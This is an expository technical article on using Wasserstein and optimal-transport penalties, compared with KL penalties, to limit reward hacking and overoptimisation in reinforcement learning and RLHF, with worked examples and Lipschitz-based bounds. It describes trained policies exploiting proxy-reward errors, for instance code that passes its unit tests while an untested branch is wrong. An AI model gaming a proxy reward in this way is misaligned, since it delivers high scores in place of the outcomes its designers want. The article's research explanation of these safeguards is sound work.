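# Wasserstein and optimal-transport penalties as safeguards against proxy-reward exploitation

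## Proxy rewards, reference policies and transport distances

A Wasserstein penalty is a term in a reinforcement-learning objective that keeps a policy near a trusted starting point, measuring distance by how far probability has to move. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each available action, and training uses a numerical reward to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The actions may be torques on a robot's joints or tokens, the words and pieces of words from which a language model builds its text. The reward is seldom exactly what the designer cares about, and hard training tends to produce behavior that earns a high reward without doing what the designer wants.

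The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give each outcome. Optimal transport instead measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one policy's distribution of outcomes into the other's. Replacing a word with a near-synonym therefore counts as a smaller change than replacing it with an unrelated word. This may make training work better without making a flawed reward any safer to train on, and most published experiments test only how well training works.

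### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward $r^*$ is what the designer wants, and nobody can write it down or query it often enough to train on it. The proxy reward $r$ is the measurable stand-in that training uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for language models, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. As Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the problem, the score is an estimate from a finite set of comparisons, and training treats it as the objective itself. The reward error is the difference between the two rewards,

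$$e(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt (or the state of the environment) and $y$ is the output. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same decomposition, with the proxy as the sum of true utility and an error term. An output with a large positive error is an exploit. It does little harm while the policy almost never produces it, but training on the proxy raises the probability of exactly such outputs. Overoptimisation begins where the proxy reward goes on rising and the true reward falls.

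Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which a small number of self-driving cars help regulate a larger population of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time. The proxy is average speed, a sensible choice because faster traffic ordinarily means shorter commutes. Training on average speed broke that correlation and produced a lower true reward than the human-like baseline policy.

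Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never any good, such as the negative of the true reward, even though training on them would also lower the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same threshold. This criterion is stricter than the one for overoptimisation. If the true reward starts at 1.0, climbs to 1.6 and slips back to 1.3 while the proxy keeps rising, the policy has been overoptimised, but this is not reward hacking because the true reward is still above its starting value.

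### The penalised objective

Since nobody can list the exploits in advance, the common remedy is to keep the policy near one whose behaviour people already accept. This reference policy, $\pi_0$, stays fixed throughout training. For a language model it is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example answers but has not yet trained on the reward. Training then maximises the expected proxy reward minus a charge for leaving the reference:

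$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two policies are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Replacing a KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty changes only $D$.

According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty's main purpose in RLHF is to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its errors are hopefully small. A large penalty coefficient $\beta$ does this but limits improvement, because the policy cannot move far from the reference even where moving would help. A small $\beta$ lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that optimising the penalised objective comes near the best true reward only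 if the reference policy or the proxy was reasonably good to begin with.

For a suitable $\beta$, a KL penalty corresponds to maximising the proxy over the policies in a ball of fixed KL radius around the reference. Wang and colleagues criticise KL regularisation because the policy still maximises the same flawed proxy inside this ball. They call it "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves, but does not correct the proxy. The criticism applies equally to a Wasserstein ball.

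Some current training runs have no explicit KL penalty. Wang and colleagues point to large language-model runs that improved reasoning without this term, one of which used rule-based rewards (an automatic check in place of a learned reward model). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that recent work sometimes omits it. A Wasserstein penalty that beats a KL penalty in an experiment has therefore beaten the traditional safeguard, which developers do not always use now.

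### Why KL is easy to compute

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is the average log ratio of their probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the average runs over outputs of the trained policy. An output that is ten times likelier under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$ enters that average as $\ln 10$, about 2.3.

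A language model computes the probabilities needed for the KL penalty as it generates text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The training program therefore samples an answer, runs the reference model over the same text, and subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's at each token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting penalty at token $t$ as $\beta\,(\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}))$, where $y_{<t}$ is the text before that token. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Computing the exact divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, which is intractable for a language model, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025)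 points out, so training relies on sampled estimates.

The KL penalty can be computed without specifying what any token means. This is convenient, but Na, Na and colleagues (2026) object to it in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. KL compares the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to the same token, and never compares one token with another. It also becomes infinite if the trained policy gives positive probability to an outcome outside the reference's support, the set of outcomes to which the reference gives positive probability.

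### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

Optimal transport also requires a ground metric $d(y,y')$, which measures how far apart two single outcomes are. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) suggests picturing the reference distribution as a pile of sand. Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to reshape this pile into the new distribution, which depends on how much sand moves and how far.

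A coupling $\gamma$ is a complete plan for moving probability from the reference policy's outcomes to the new policy's. For finitely many outcomes, it is a table in which the entry $\gamma(y,y')$ is the amount of probability moved from reference outcome $y$ to new outcome $y'$. Each row must add up to the reference policy's probability for that outcome, and each column to the new policy's. A plan may split the probability at one outcome among several destinations. This is sometimes necessary, for example when the reference policy puts all its probability on one outcome and the new policy divides it equally between two.

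The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan, and $W_2$ does the same with squared distances and takes the root at the end:

$$W_1(\pi,\pi_0) = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,d(y,y'), \qquad W_2(\pi,\pi_0) = \Big(\min_{\gamma}\sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,d(y,y')^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Squaring makes one long move count more than several short ones of the same total length. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The same construction also works with a cost that is not a metric, such as one that breaks the triangle inequality, but the result is then an optimal-transport cost and not strictly a Wasserstein distance.

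### An example with three tokens

Na and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which a model must name the object in a picture of a small cat. Their reference policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten", and another favours "table". The version below drops a fourth word, "dog", and uses invented probabilities, all nonzero so that KL stays finite. The ground distance is 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten" and 1 between any other two tokens.

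| Policy | cat | kitten | table | KL from reference | $W_1$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.46 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

For policy A, "kitten" contributes $0.90\ln(0.90/0.05) = 0.90\ln 18$ to the KL divergence, "cat" contributes $0.05\ln(0.05/0.90) = -0.05\ln 18$, and "table" contributes nothing because its probability has not changed. The total is $0.85\ln 18$, or about 2.46. Policy B gives the same sum with "table" in place of "kitten", so the KL penalty is the same for both policies.

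For both policies, the transport calculation moves the same surplus of 0.85 probability away from "cat". Under policy A it moves a distance of 0.2, for a $W_1$ of $0.85\times 0.2 = 0.17$, and under policy B it moves a distance of 1, for a $W_1$ of 0.85. In the original example, where the supports do not match, KL diverges, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded relative of KL) is the same for both policies.

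The difference between A and B comes entirely from the chosen distances. If "cat" and "table" were 0.2 apart and "cat" and "kitten" were 1 apart, the ranking would reverse. The calculation uses neither reward, so a small $W_1$ alone does not show whether the new outputs are good.

### The dual form, and MMD

$W_1$ has a second definition that mentions no transport plan. Call a function $f$ 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the ground distance between two outcomes, that is, $|f(y)-f(y')|\le d(y,y')$ for every pair. (The Lipschitz constant of a function is its largest change per unit of distance, so these are the functions whose constant is at most 1.) Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, state the result, known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

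$$W_1(\pi,\pi_0) = \sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[f(y)]\Big).$$

$W_1$ is the largest gap between the two policies in the average value of any 1-Lipschitz function. For policy A, the function $f$ that is 0.2 on "kitten" and 0 elsewhere averages 0.01 under the reference and 0.18 under A. The gap of 0.17 matches the value from the transport plan. Any transport plan gives an upper bound on $W_1$ and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound, so when the two bounds are equal, they give $W_1$ itself. For policy B, the function that is 1 on "table" and 0 elsewhere likewise gives 0.85.

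In the dual form, a neural network can represent $f$ and be trained from samples alone. The dual form also applies to proxy rewards, because reward error is itself a function of the output. If that error is smooth enough to be one of the functions in the supremum, $W_1$ limits how much its average can grow.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from the same construction with a different class of test functions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues treat both as members of one family, in which the choice of functions fixes the distance, and they show that this family and the one to which KL belongs share only a single non-trivial member, the total variation distance. MMD takes its functions from a kernel $K(y,y')$, a measure of similarity between two outcomes, and for this class the best function has a closed form. What remains is three averages, as Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized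 Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}[K(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,z\sim\pi_0}[K(y,z)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim\pi_0}[K(z,z')].$$

The outer terms measure how similar each policy's outputs are to one another, and the middle term measures how similar the two policies' outputs are to each other. If a token has similarity 1 with itself, "cat" and "kitten" have similarity 0.8, and all other pairs have similarity 0, the MMD from the reference is about 0.54 for policy A and 1.20 for policy B. $W_1$ ranks the policies in the same order, but the MMD requires no optimisation. Computing $W_1$ exactly means solving a linear program, so Na and colleagues use the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version that takes less computation.

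The penalty also depends on which distributions $D$ compares. For KL, it makes no difference whether $D$ compares next-token distributions or whole answers, because the expected sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence between whole answers. Wasserstein distances have no such identity. Na and colleagues sum the transport distances between next-token distributions at each position, and this sum generally differs from the transport distance between complete answers. In control problems, $D$ can compare either the distribution of actions in each state or the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. Laidlaw and colleagues use a chi-squared divergence rather than a transport distance, and they argue for applying it to the occupancy measure because that also reflects where the actions lead.

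### Three uses of a transport distance

Policy-optimisation papers with "Wasserstein" in the title may use the distance in quite different ways. The survey by Zhu and colleagues lists regulariser, trust-region constraint and ambiguity set as separate roles. The penalty described so far is the regulariser.

A fixed-reference penalty uses the transport distance from the policy in training to a policy that never changes. Na and colleagues use this penalty for language models. Wu and colleagues use it in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed log of past experience and the reference is the behaviour policy that produced the log. At every stage of training, the policy is penalised for its total distance from the reference, regardless of how it got there.

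A transport distance can also limit each update, measured from the previous policy to the new one. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (2022), Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues choose at each step the policy with the highest estimated gain, subject to an average transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$ from the current policy. This trust region is meant to keep the gain estimates valid, since they come from data that the current policy collected. The region moves with the policy after each update, so it can steady training and still let the policy drift to an exploit. In the three-token example, a limit of 0.01 on $W_1$ per update would still let training go from the reference to policy B in 85 updates. *JKO-GRPO* (2026), a recent method of this kind, adds Wasserstein proximal steps to the training of robot-control models.

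**An uncertainty set around a reward model.** Wang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to compare distributions over reward functions, not policies. The ground metric is the distance between two lists of scores for the same answers. For each prompt, the uncertainty set contains every list of average scores within a distance $\delta$ of the reward model's own list. The policy minimises its worst-case regret over all rewards in that set, where regret is its shortfall against the best policy under the same reward. With the version of the distance that their algorithm uses, the worst case changes the score of only one answer, by the full $\delta$. This is the answer with the largest $r_i - \delta\pi_i$, where $r_i$ is its proxy score and $\pi_i$ its probability under the policy. The correction therefore acts as a bonus for high-scoring answers to which the policy gives low probability.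 As $\delta$ grows, the solution tends to the uniform distribution over all answers, and no reference policy counteracts this. Their experiments measure overoptimisation, but they set the explicit KL penalty to zero and test a corrected reward signal, so they are not evidence about a penalty on the distance between policies. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a variant that draws the uncertainty set around a data distribution.

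Trust regions and uncertainty sets are easy to confuse because their mathematics overlaps. Terpin and colleagues borrow their duality argument from the literature on uncertainty sets, but warn that the problems differ because the learner picks the best member of a trust region, whereas an imagined adversary picks the worst member of an uncertainty set.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on transport penalties comes in three forms. Theoretical results bound the true reward under assumptions about the reward error. Measurements on samples of text test, without any training, whether an estimated distance tracks anything useful. Controlled experiments compare policies trained under different penalties in simulated robots, offline reinforcement learning and language models. A literature search up to October 2026 found no study of a deployed system.

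The controlled experiments need the most careful reading, because many of them train and score the policy on the same reward. A gain there shows only that the penalty helped training. Offline reinforcement learning has a related but different problem. A policy that strays from the logged data can favor actions whose values are overestimated, but Laidlaw and colleagues observe that this happens because the data has thin coverage, whereas a proxy reward is itself wrong. To show that a penalty reduces exploitation, an experiment has to track a second reward that the policy never trains on. Gao and colleagues did this in 2023 by scoring a policy with a stronger "gold" reward model alongside the proxy.

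## Theory: what a Lipschitz assumption guarantees

A small Wasserstein distance constrains the true reward only when the reward error changes gradually, so that neighbouring outputs have similar errors. Moving probability a short distance then adds little error, which gives a lower bound on the true gain.

### The bound

Fix a prompt and suppose the reward error $e = r - r^*$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the ground metric:

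$$e(y') - e(y) \le L\,d(y,y') \quad\text{for every pair of outputs.}$$

The constant $L$ is in units of reward per unit of ground distance. Now take any coupling $\gamma$ that turns the reference policy $\pi_0$ into the trained policy $\pi$. Probability that moves from $y$ to $y'$ exchanges the error $e(y)$ for $e(y')$, so the mean error changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] = \sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,\big(e(y')-e(y)\big) \le L\sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,d(y,y').$$

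The equality holds because the rows of the coupling add up to $\pi_0$ and the columns to $\pi$. The inequality holds for every coupling, including the cheapest, for which the right-hand side is $L\,W_1(\pi,\pi_0)$. The true gain is the proxy gain minus the rise in mean error, so

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{proxy gain} - L\,W_1(\pi,\pi_0).$$

Suppose training raised the proxy reward by 3 and moved the policy a distance of $W_1 = 2$. If the proxy's error has Lipschitz constant $L = 0.5$, error accounts for at most 1 point of the gain, and the true reward has risen by at least 2. If $L = 2$, error could account for 4 points, and the bound guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 1. The bound rules out a fall in true reward only when $L$ is at most 1.5, the proxy gain per unit of distance. A reward model that overrates every answer by 10 points has $L = 0$, so a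 constant error does not weaken the bound.

The right-hand side of the bound is the penalised objective with $\beta = L$, up to a constant, so training with that coefficient maximises the guaranteed gain in true reward over the reference policy. The reference policy itself has a guaranteed gain of zero. The best policy under this objective therefore has a guaranteed gain of at least zero, and its true reward cannot be below the reference's. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Overoptimisation remains possible, because an earlier policy in the same run may have had a higher true reward despite a lower guaranteed gain.

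The guarantee can also fail if $W_1$ is underestimated. A trained test function gives a lower bound on the distance, so using it can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. An explicit transport plan gives an upper bound, so the guarantee computed from it still holds.

### Why the bound cannot be improved

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality defines $W_1$ as the largest gap in means that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce. Multiplying those functions by $L$ gives

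$$\sup_{e\ L\text{-Lipschitz}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]\big) = L\,W_1(\pi,\pi_0).$$

The penalty therefore equals the most damage that an $L$-Lipschitz error could do, so $L$, the proxy and the two policies alone are not enough to guarantee a larger gain. In the three-token example of the previous section, policy B moves 0.85 of the probability mass from "cat" to "table", which are a distance of 1 apart. With $L = 1$, an error of 1 on "table" and 0 elsewhere raises the mean error by 0.85, which equals the penalty.

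The guarantee assumes the worst error for each policy, but a real reward model has a single error function, fixed before training starts. The true gain will therefore usually be higher than the guarantee, though probably by less than if the errors were random, because training shifts the policy toward outputs with positive error.

A valid lower bound on reward can be a poor training objective. Wang and colleagues included among their baselines a plain worst-case method, which trains the policy against the least favourable reward in an uncertainty set. Its held-out gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without that protection. These figures do not carry over to a Lipschitz penalty, because the uncertainty set limits how much the scores can change but ignores distances between answers.

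### The slope of the error, not of the reward

The bound assumes a limit on how steeply the error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward, can change, but it doesn't limit how steep either reward is. For example, suppose a program earns a proxy reward of 1 for passing its unit tests and a true reward of 1 for being correct on every input. Deleting a character that breaks the whole program drops both rewards to 0, so the error stays at 0. Deleting a character in a branch that no test reaches leaves the proxy reward at 1 but drops the true reward to 0. Only this second edit matters for the bound, because it raises the error from 0 to 1.

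$L$ can be bounded using the smoothness of the two rewards separately, since two $K$-Lipschitz rewards differ by a function that is at most $2K$-Lipschitz. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses this fact in comparing reward functions without training a policy on them. It needs smoothness because two rewards could otherwise agree at every point compared and differ without limit elsewhere.

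For certifying a gain, this route always fails. Let the proxy have Lipschitz constant $L_r$ and the true reward $L_*$, which gives $L_r + L_*$ for the error. The proxy gain is itself at most $L_r W_1$, by the same argument as before, so

$$\text{proxy gain} - (L_r+L_*)\,W_1 \;\le\; -L_*\,W_1 \;\le\; 0.$$

A positive guarantee requires the error, meaning the difference between the proxy and the true reward, to be less steep than the proxy. Showing this takes evidence that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together, so that most of their slopes cancel in the difference. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a proxy equal to the negative of the true reward is exactly as smooth as the true reward.

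### What other divergences assume

Every divergence in common use gives a bound of the same form once the right condition holds for the error.

| Divergence | Condition on the reward error | Largest rise in the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | Size at most $M$ everywhere | $2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ |
| KL | Size at most $M$ everywhere | $M\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ |
| KL | Sub-Gaussian under the reference, with variance factor $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ |
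| Chi-squared | Variance at most $v$ under the reference | $\sqrt{v\,\chi^2}$ |
| $W_1$ | $L$-Lipschitz in the ground metric | $L\,W_1$ |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move, regardless of how far. *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, 2024) notes that $W_1$ reduces to total variation under the discrete metric, which puts every two distinct outcomes at distance 1. An error between $-M$ and $M$ has Lipschitz constant at most $2M$ in that metric, so the first row of the table is a special case of the last row, with this uninformative distance.

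Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, turns the first row into the second. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, objects that reward models usually have no upper or lower limit, because their last layer outputs an unrestricted number. He replaces boundedness with a condition on the tails. A function is sub-Gaussian under the reference if its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, or formally if

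$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(f-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}f)}\big]\le \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2 \quad\text{for all } t.$$

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds the mean of any function $h$ under the new policy: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^h]$. Suppose $f$ is sub-Gaussian under $\pi_0$ with parameter $\sigma$. Setting $h = t(f-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}f)$ with $t>0$ and dividing by $t$ shows that the mean of $f$ rises by at most $\mathrm{KL}/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing the best $t$ reduces this bound to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh states the result for rewards, but the argument also applies to other functions, including the reward error, under the same tail assumption. For tails between Gaussian and exponential, he adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. The KL penalty fails for still heavier tails, which the next section discusses together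 with the loss of the support constraint.

The chi-squared row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The rise in mean error equals the average under $\pi_0$ of the product of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)$ and $(e-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}e)$. The mean square of the first factor is the chi-squared divergence, and the mean square of the second is the variance of $e$, so the rise is at most the square root of the divergence times the variance.

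The three-token example shows how a ground metric can tighten the bound on added error. Suppose the error is 1 on "table" and 0 on "cat" and "kitten". Policy A, which moves 0.85 of probability from "cat" to "kitten", adds no error. Policy B, which moves the same amount to "table", adds 0.85. Shifting the error to lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ doesn't change these increases. After that shift, the upper bound on the increase for each policy is 0.85 from total variation, 1.11 from KL and about 0.85 from chi-squared. The $W_1$ bound with $L = 1$ is 0.17 for A and 0.85 for B, so it is the only one of the four that rules out a large increase for A.

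If the exploit is on "kitten" instead, the error changes by 1 over a distance of 0.2, so $L$ is 5. The $W_1$ bound becomes 0.85 for policy A, which is no better than the total variation bound. For policy B it becomes 4.25, which is uninformative because an error between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than 1. When the error changes sharply over a short distance, the transport bound can therefore be worse than one that ignores distance.

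The variance and tail conditions concern the error on outputs that the reference policy produces. People could therefore estimate the variance by sampling and grading such outputs, though a finite sample gives little information about the extreme tail. The Lipschitz condition concerns every output, including those the reference never produces. This allows $W_1$ to cover new outputs, but it also means that nobody can check the condition from reference samples alone.

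Mroueh applies the bounded-error case to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere, then by his total variation formula the gap between proxy gain and true gain is at most $1.39\varepsilon$ for $n = 10$. The KL divergence for $n = 10$ is at most 1.40, from which Pinsker's inequality gives the looser bound of $1.67\varepsilon$.

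His analysis also shows that if the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, no training algorithm can raise it by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the reward's sub-Gaussian parameter. He then assumes that the proxy increasingly overrates outputs as the policy drifts, and subtracts a term proportional to a KL divergence from the bound on the true gain. He offers this to explain the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2023. Because the growing overestimate is an assumption, the result describes overoptimisation but does not predict when it starts.

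### When a KL limit already limits transport

For some reference policies, a small KL divergence forces a small $W_1$. Suppose every 1-Lipschitz function is sub-Gaussian under $\pi_0$ with the same variance factor $\sigma^2$. Applying Mroueh's inequality to each of them and taking the largest gap gives a transport inequality:

$$W_1(\pi,\pi_0)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

If all of a reference's outputs lie within a ground distance $D$ of one another, the reference satisfies the inequality with $\sigma = D/2$, because a function with range $D$ is sub-Gaussian with that factor. In the three-token example, $D$ is 1 and the KL is 2.46, so $W_1$ can be at most 1.11. The actual values are 0.17 and 0.85. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ also satisfies the inequality, with equality when only its mean changes. Shifting the mean by $m$ gives $W_1 = m$ and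 $\mathrm{KL} = m^2/2\sigma^2$.

Where such an inequality holds, a KL penalty already protects against Lipschitz errors, because the mean error rises by at most $L\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But a small $W_1$ does not imply a small KL. Suppose a robot's reference policy picks a torque, and training shifts the mean torque by 0.4. $W_1$ is 0.4 whatever the policy's standard deviation, but the KL is 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.4, 50 if it is 0.04, and infinite if the policy has no randomness.

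In theory, if the proxy reward's error is Lipschitz, a Wasserstein penalty lets the policy change more than a KL penalty does, with the same guarantee. For example, it permits a small shift of a nearly deterministic action, which KL forbids. These extra changes are safe only where the error is smooth.

### Tasks with many steps

A robot or a game-playing agent earns reward at every step, and its early actions affect which states it meets later. A discount factor $\lambda<1$ weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\lambda^t$. Zhu and colleagues write the discounted return as the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by $1-\lambda$. If $W_1$ compares occupancy measures, the earlier argument still applies with a penalty of $L\,W_1/(1-\lambda)$, and it requires no condition on the environment.

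Most penalties compare action distributions in each state instead, because those are much easier to compute. But two policies can choose nearly the same action in every state and still end up visiting very different ones.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how such differences accumulate in a neighbouring problem, where an agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment. Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is off by at most $\Delta$ in $W_1$, and a step of the dynamics stretches distances between states by at most a factor $K$. Each step then multiplies the existing discrepancy by $K$ and adds a new $\Delta$, which gives

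$$W_1\text{ after } n \text{ steps}\;\le\;\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

For $\Delta = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 if $K = 0.9$, 0.5 if $K = 1$ and 455 if $K = 1.2$. Asadi and colleagues show that linear, deterministic models reach the bound, so the error can grow this fast.

Changing the policy sets off the same process. Let $L_p$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, so that moving the state or the action by a distance $d$ moves the next state's distribution by at most $L_p d$ in $W_1$. Let $L_\pi$ be the constant of the trained policy, which limits how fast its action distribution changes with the state. A discrepancy in the state then grows by up to $L_p(1+L_\pi)$ per step, once through the dynamics directly and once through the policy's reaction to the new state. Metelli proves that if $\lambda L_p(1+L_\pi)<1$, the discounted distributions of visited states,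 $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\pi_0}$, satisfy

$$W_1(\mu_\pi,\mu_{\pi_0})\le\frac{\lambda L_p}{1-\lambda L_p(1+L_\pi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[W_1(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_0(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The average on the right runs over states that the reference visits, and only the trained policy has to be smooth.

Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, give the matching result for returns. They study how much an imitator loses against the expert it copies, but their theorem holds for any reward, so it applies to the reward error with the reference as the expert and the trained policy as the imitator. The proof compares the two policies' next actions in each state that the reference visits, assuming that the trained policy takes over afterwards. The total future error is then a function of the action, and if its Lipschitz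 constant is $L_Q$, the difference in that state is at most $L_Q$ times the transport distance between the two action distributions. Adding up over time gives

$$\text{true gain}\ge\text{proxy gain}-\frac{L_Q}{1-\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[W_1(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_0(\cdot\mid s))\big],\qquad L_Q\le\frac{L}{1-\lambda L_p(1+L_\pi)},$$

where both gains are differences in discounted return. With $L = 0.5$, $L_p = 0.8$, $L_\pi = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, each unit of average action distance costs up to 37 units of return. At $\lambda = 0.99$ it costs about 1,000.

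Those numbers hold only if $\lambda L_p(1+L_\pi)<1$, a condition Maran and colleagues call "very demanding and often unrealistic". Practitioners usually set the discount factor $\lambda$ close to 1, so the condition requires either $L_p<1$ or $L_\pi$ near zero. Dynamics with $L_p<1$ would pull all states together whenever the agent repeats the same actions, and a policy with $L_\pi$ near zero hardly reacts to the state, so it can control very little.

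They also use an example to show what happens when the condition fails. The state is a number between $-1$ and $1$, each step multiplies it by 1.15 and clips it to that range, and the reward equals the state. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the return's maximum slope is about 7.27. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the product $\lambda L_p$ is 1.035, so the condition fails and the slope at zero is infinite, even though the dynamics and reward are continuous. In a companion theorem, they prove that no finite constant works for all smooth environments and smooth policies.

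A weaker bound on the loss still holds when the state and action spaces are bounded. It grows with the distance raised to a power $\alpha$, which must be at most 1 and below $-\log\lambda/\log(L_p(1+L_\pi))$. This second limit is about 0.75 in the example at $\lambda = 0.9$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, reducing the distance by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10.

The return's Lipschitz constant is finite when the number of steps is fixed, but it can still be very large. *Projection by Convolution* (2024) constructs a task in which every one-step Lipschitz constant is independent of the horizon $H$, but the return's constant is of order $L_p^{H-2}$. For $L_p = 2$ and $H = 12$, $L_p^{H-2}$ is 1,024.

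Text generation is a many-step task as well, with the text so far as the state. Measure the distance between two answers by adding up the distances between their tokens, position by position. Appending a token then adds its distance to the existing one, so $L_p = 1$, and with no discounting the condition fails for any policy that reacts to its context. A direct calculation gives a finite but growing bound: if the two policies' next-token distributions differ by $w$ on average at each position, the distance between whole answers after $T$ tokens is at most

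$$w\,\big(1+(1+L_\pi)+\dots+(1+L_\pi)^{T-1}\big).$$

For $T = 500$ and $L_\pi = 0.01$ this is about $14{,}400\,w$, while the per-token distances sum to $500\,w$. The per-token sum that Na and colleagues penalise can therefore be small while the complete answers are far apart, so the $L\,W_1$ bound does not apply to it directly.

### Errors that jump

Every error function on a finite set of outputs has a Lipschitz constant, which is its largest change per unit of distance. The assumption therefore always holds for text, but the constant can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. In the program with an untested branch, deleting one character changes the error by 1. If the ground metric is the share of characters that differ, and the program has 1,000 characters, $L$ is at least 1,000.

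Negation has the same effect. "This drug is safe for children" and "This drug is not safe for children" differ by one word, but their true rewards may be at opposite ends of the scale. If the reward model misses the "not", its error jumps by nearly the whole range from one sentence to the other. A metric that placed the two sentences far apart would repair the bound. The section on ground metrics covers whether distances between text embeddings do this.

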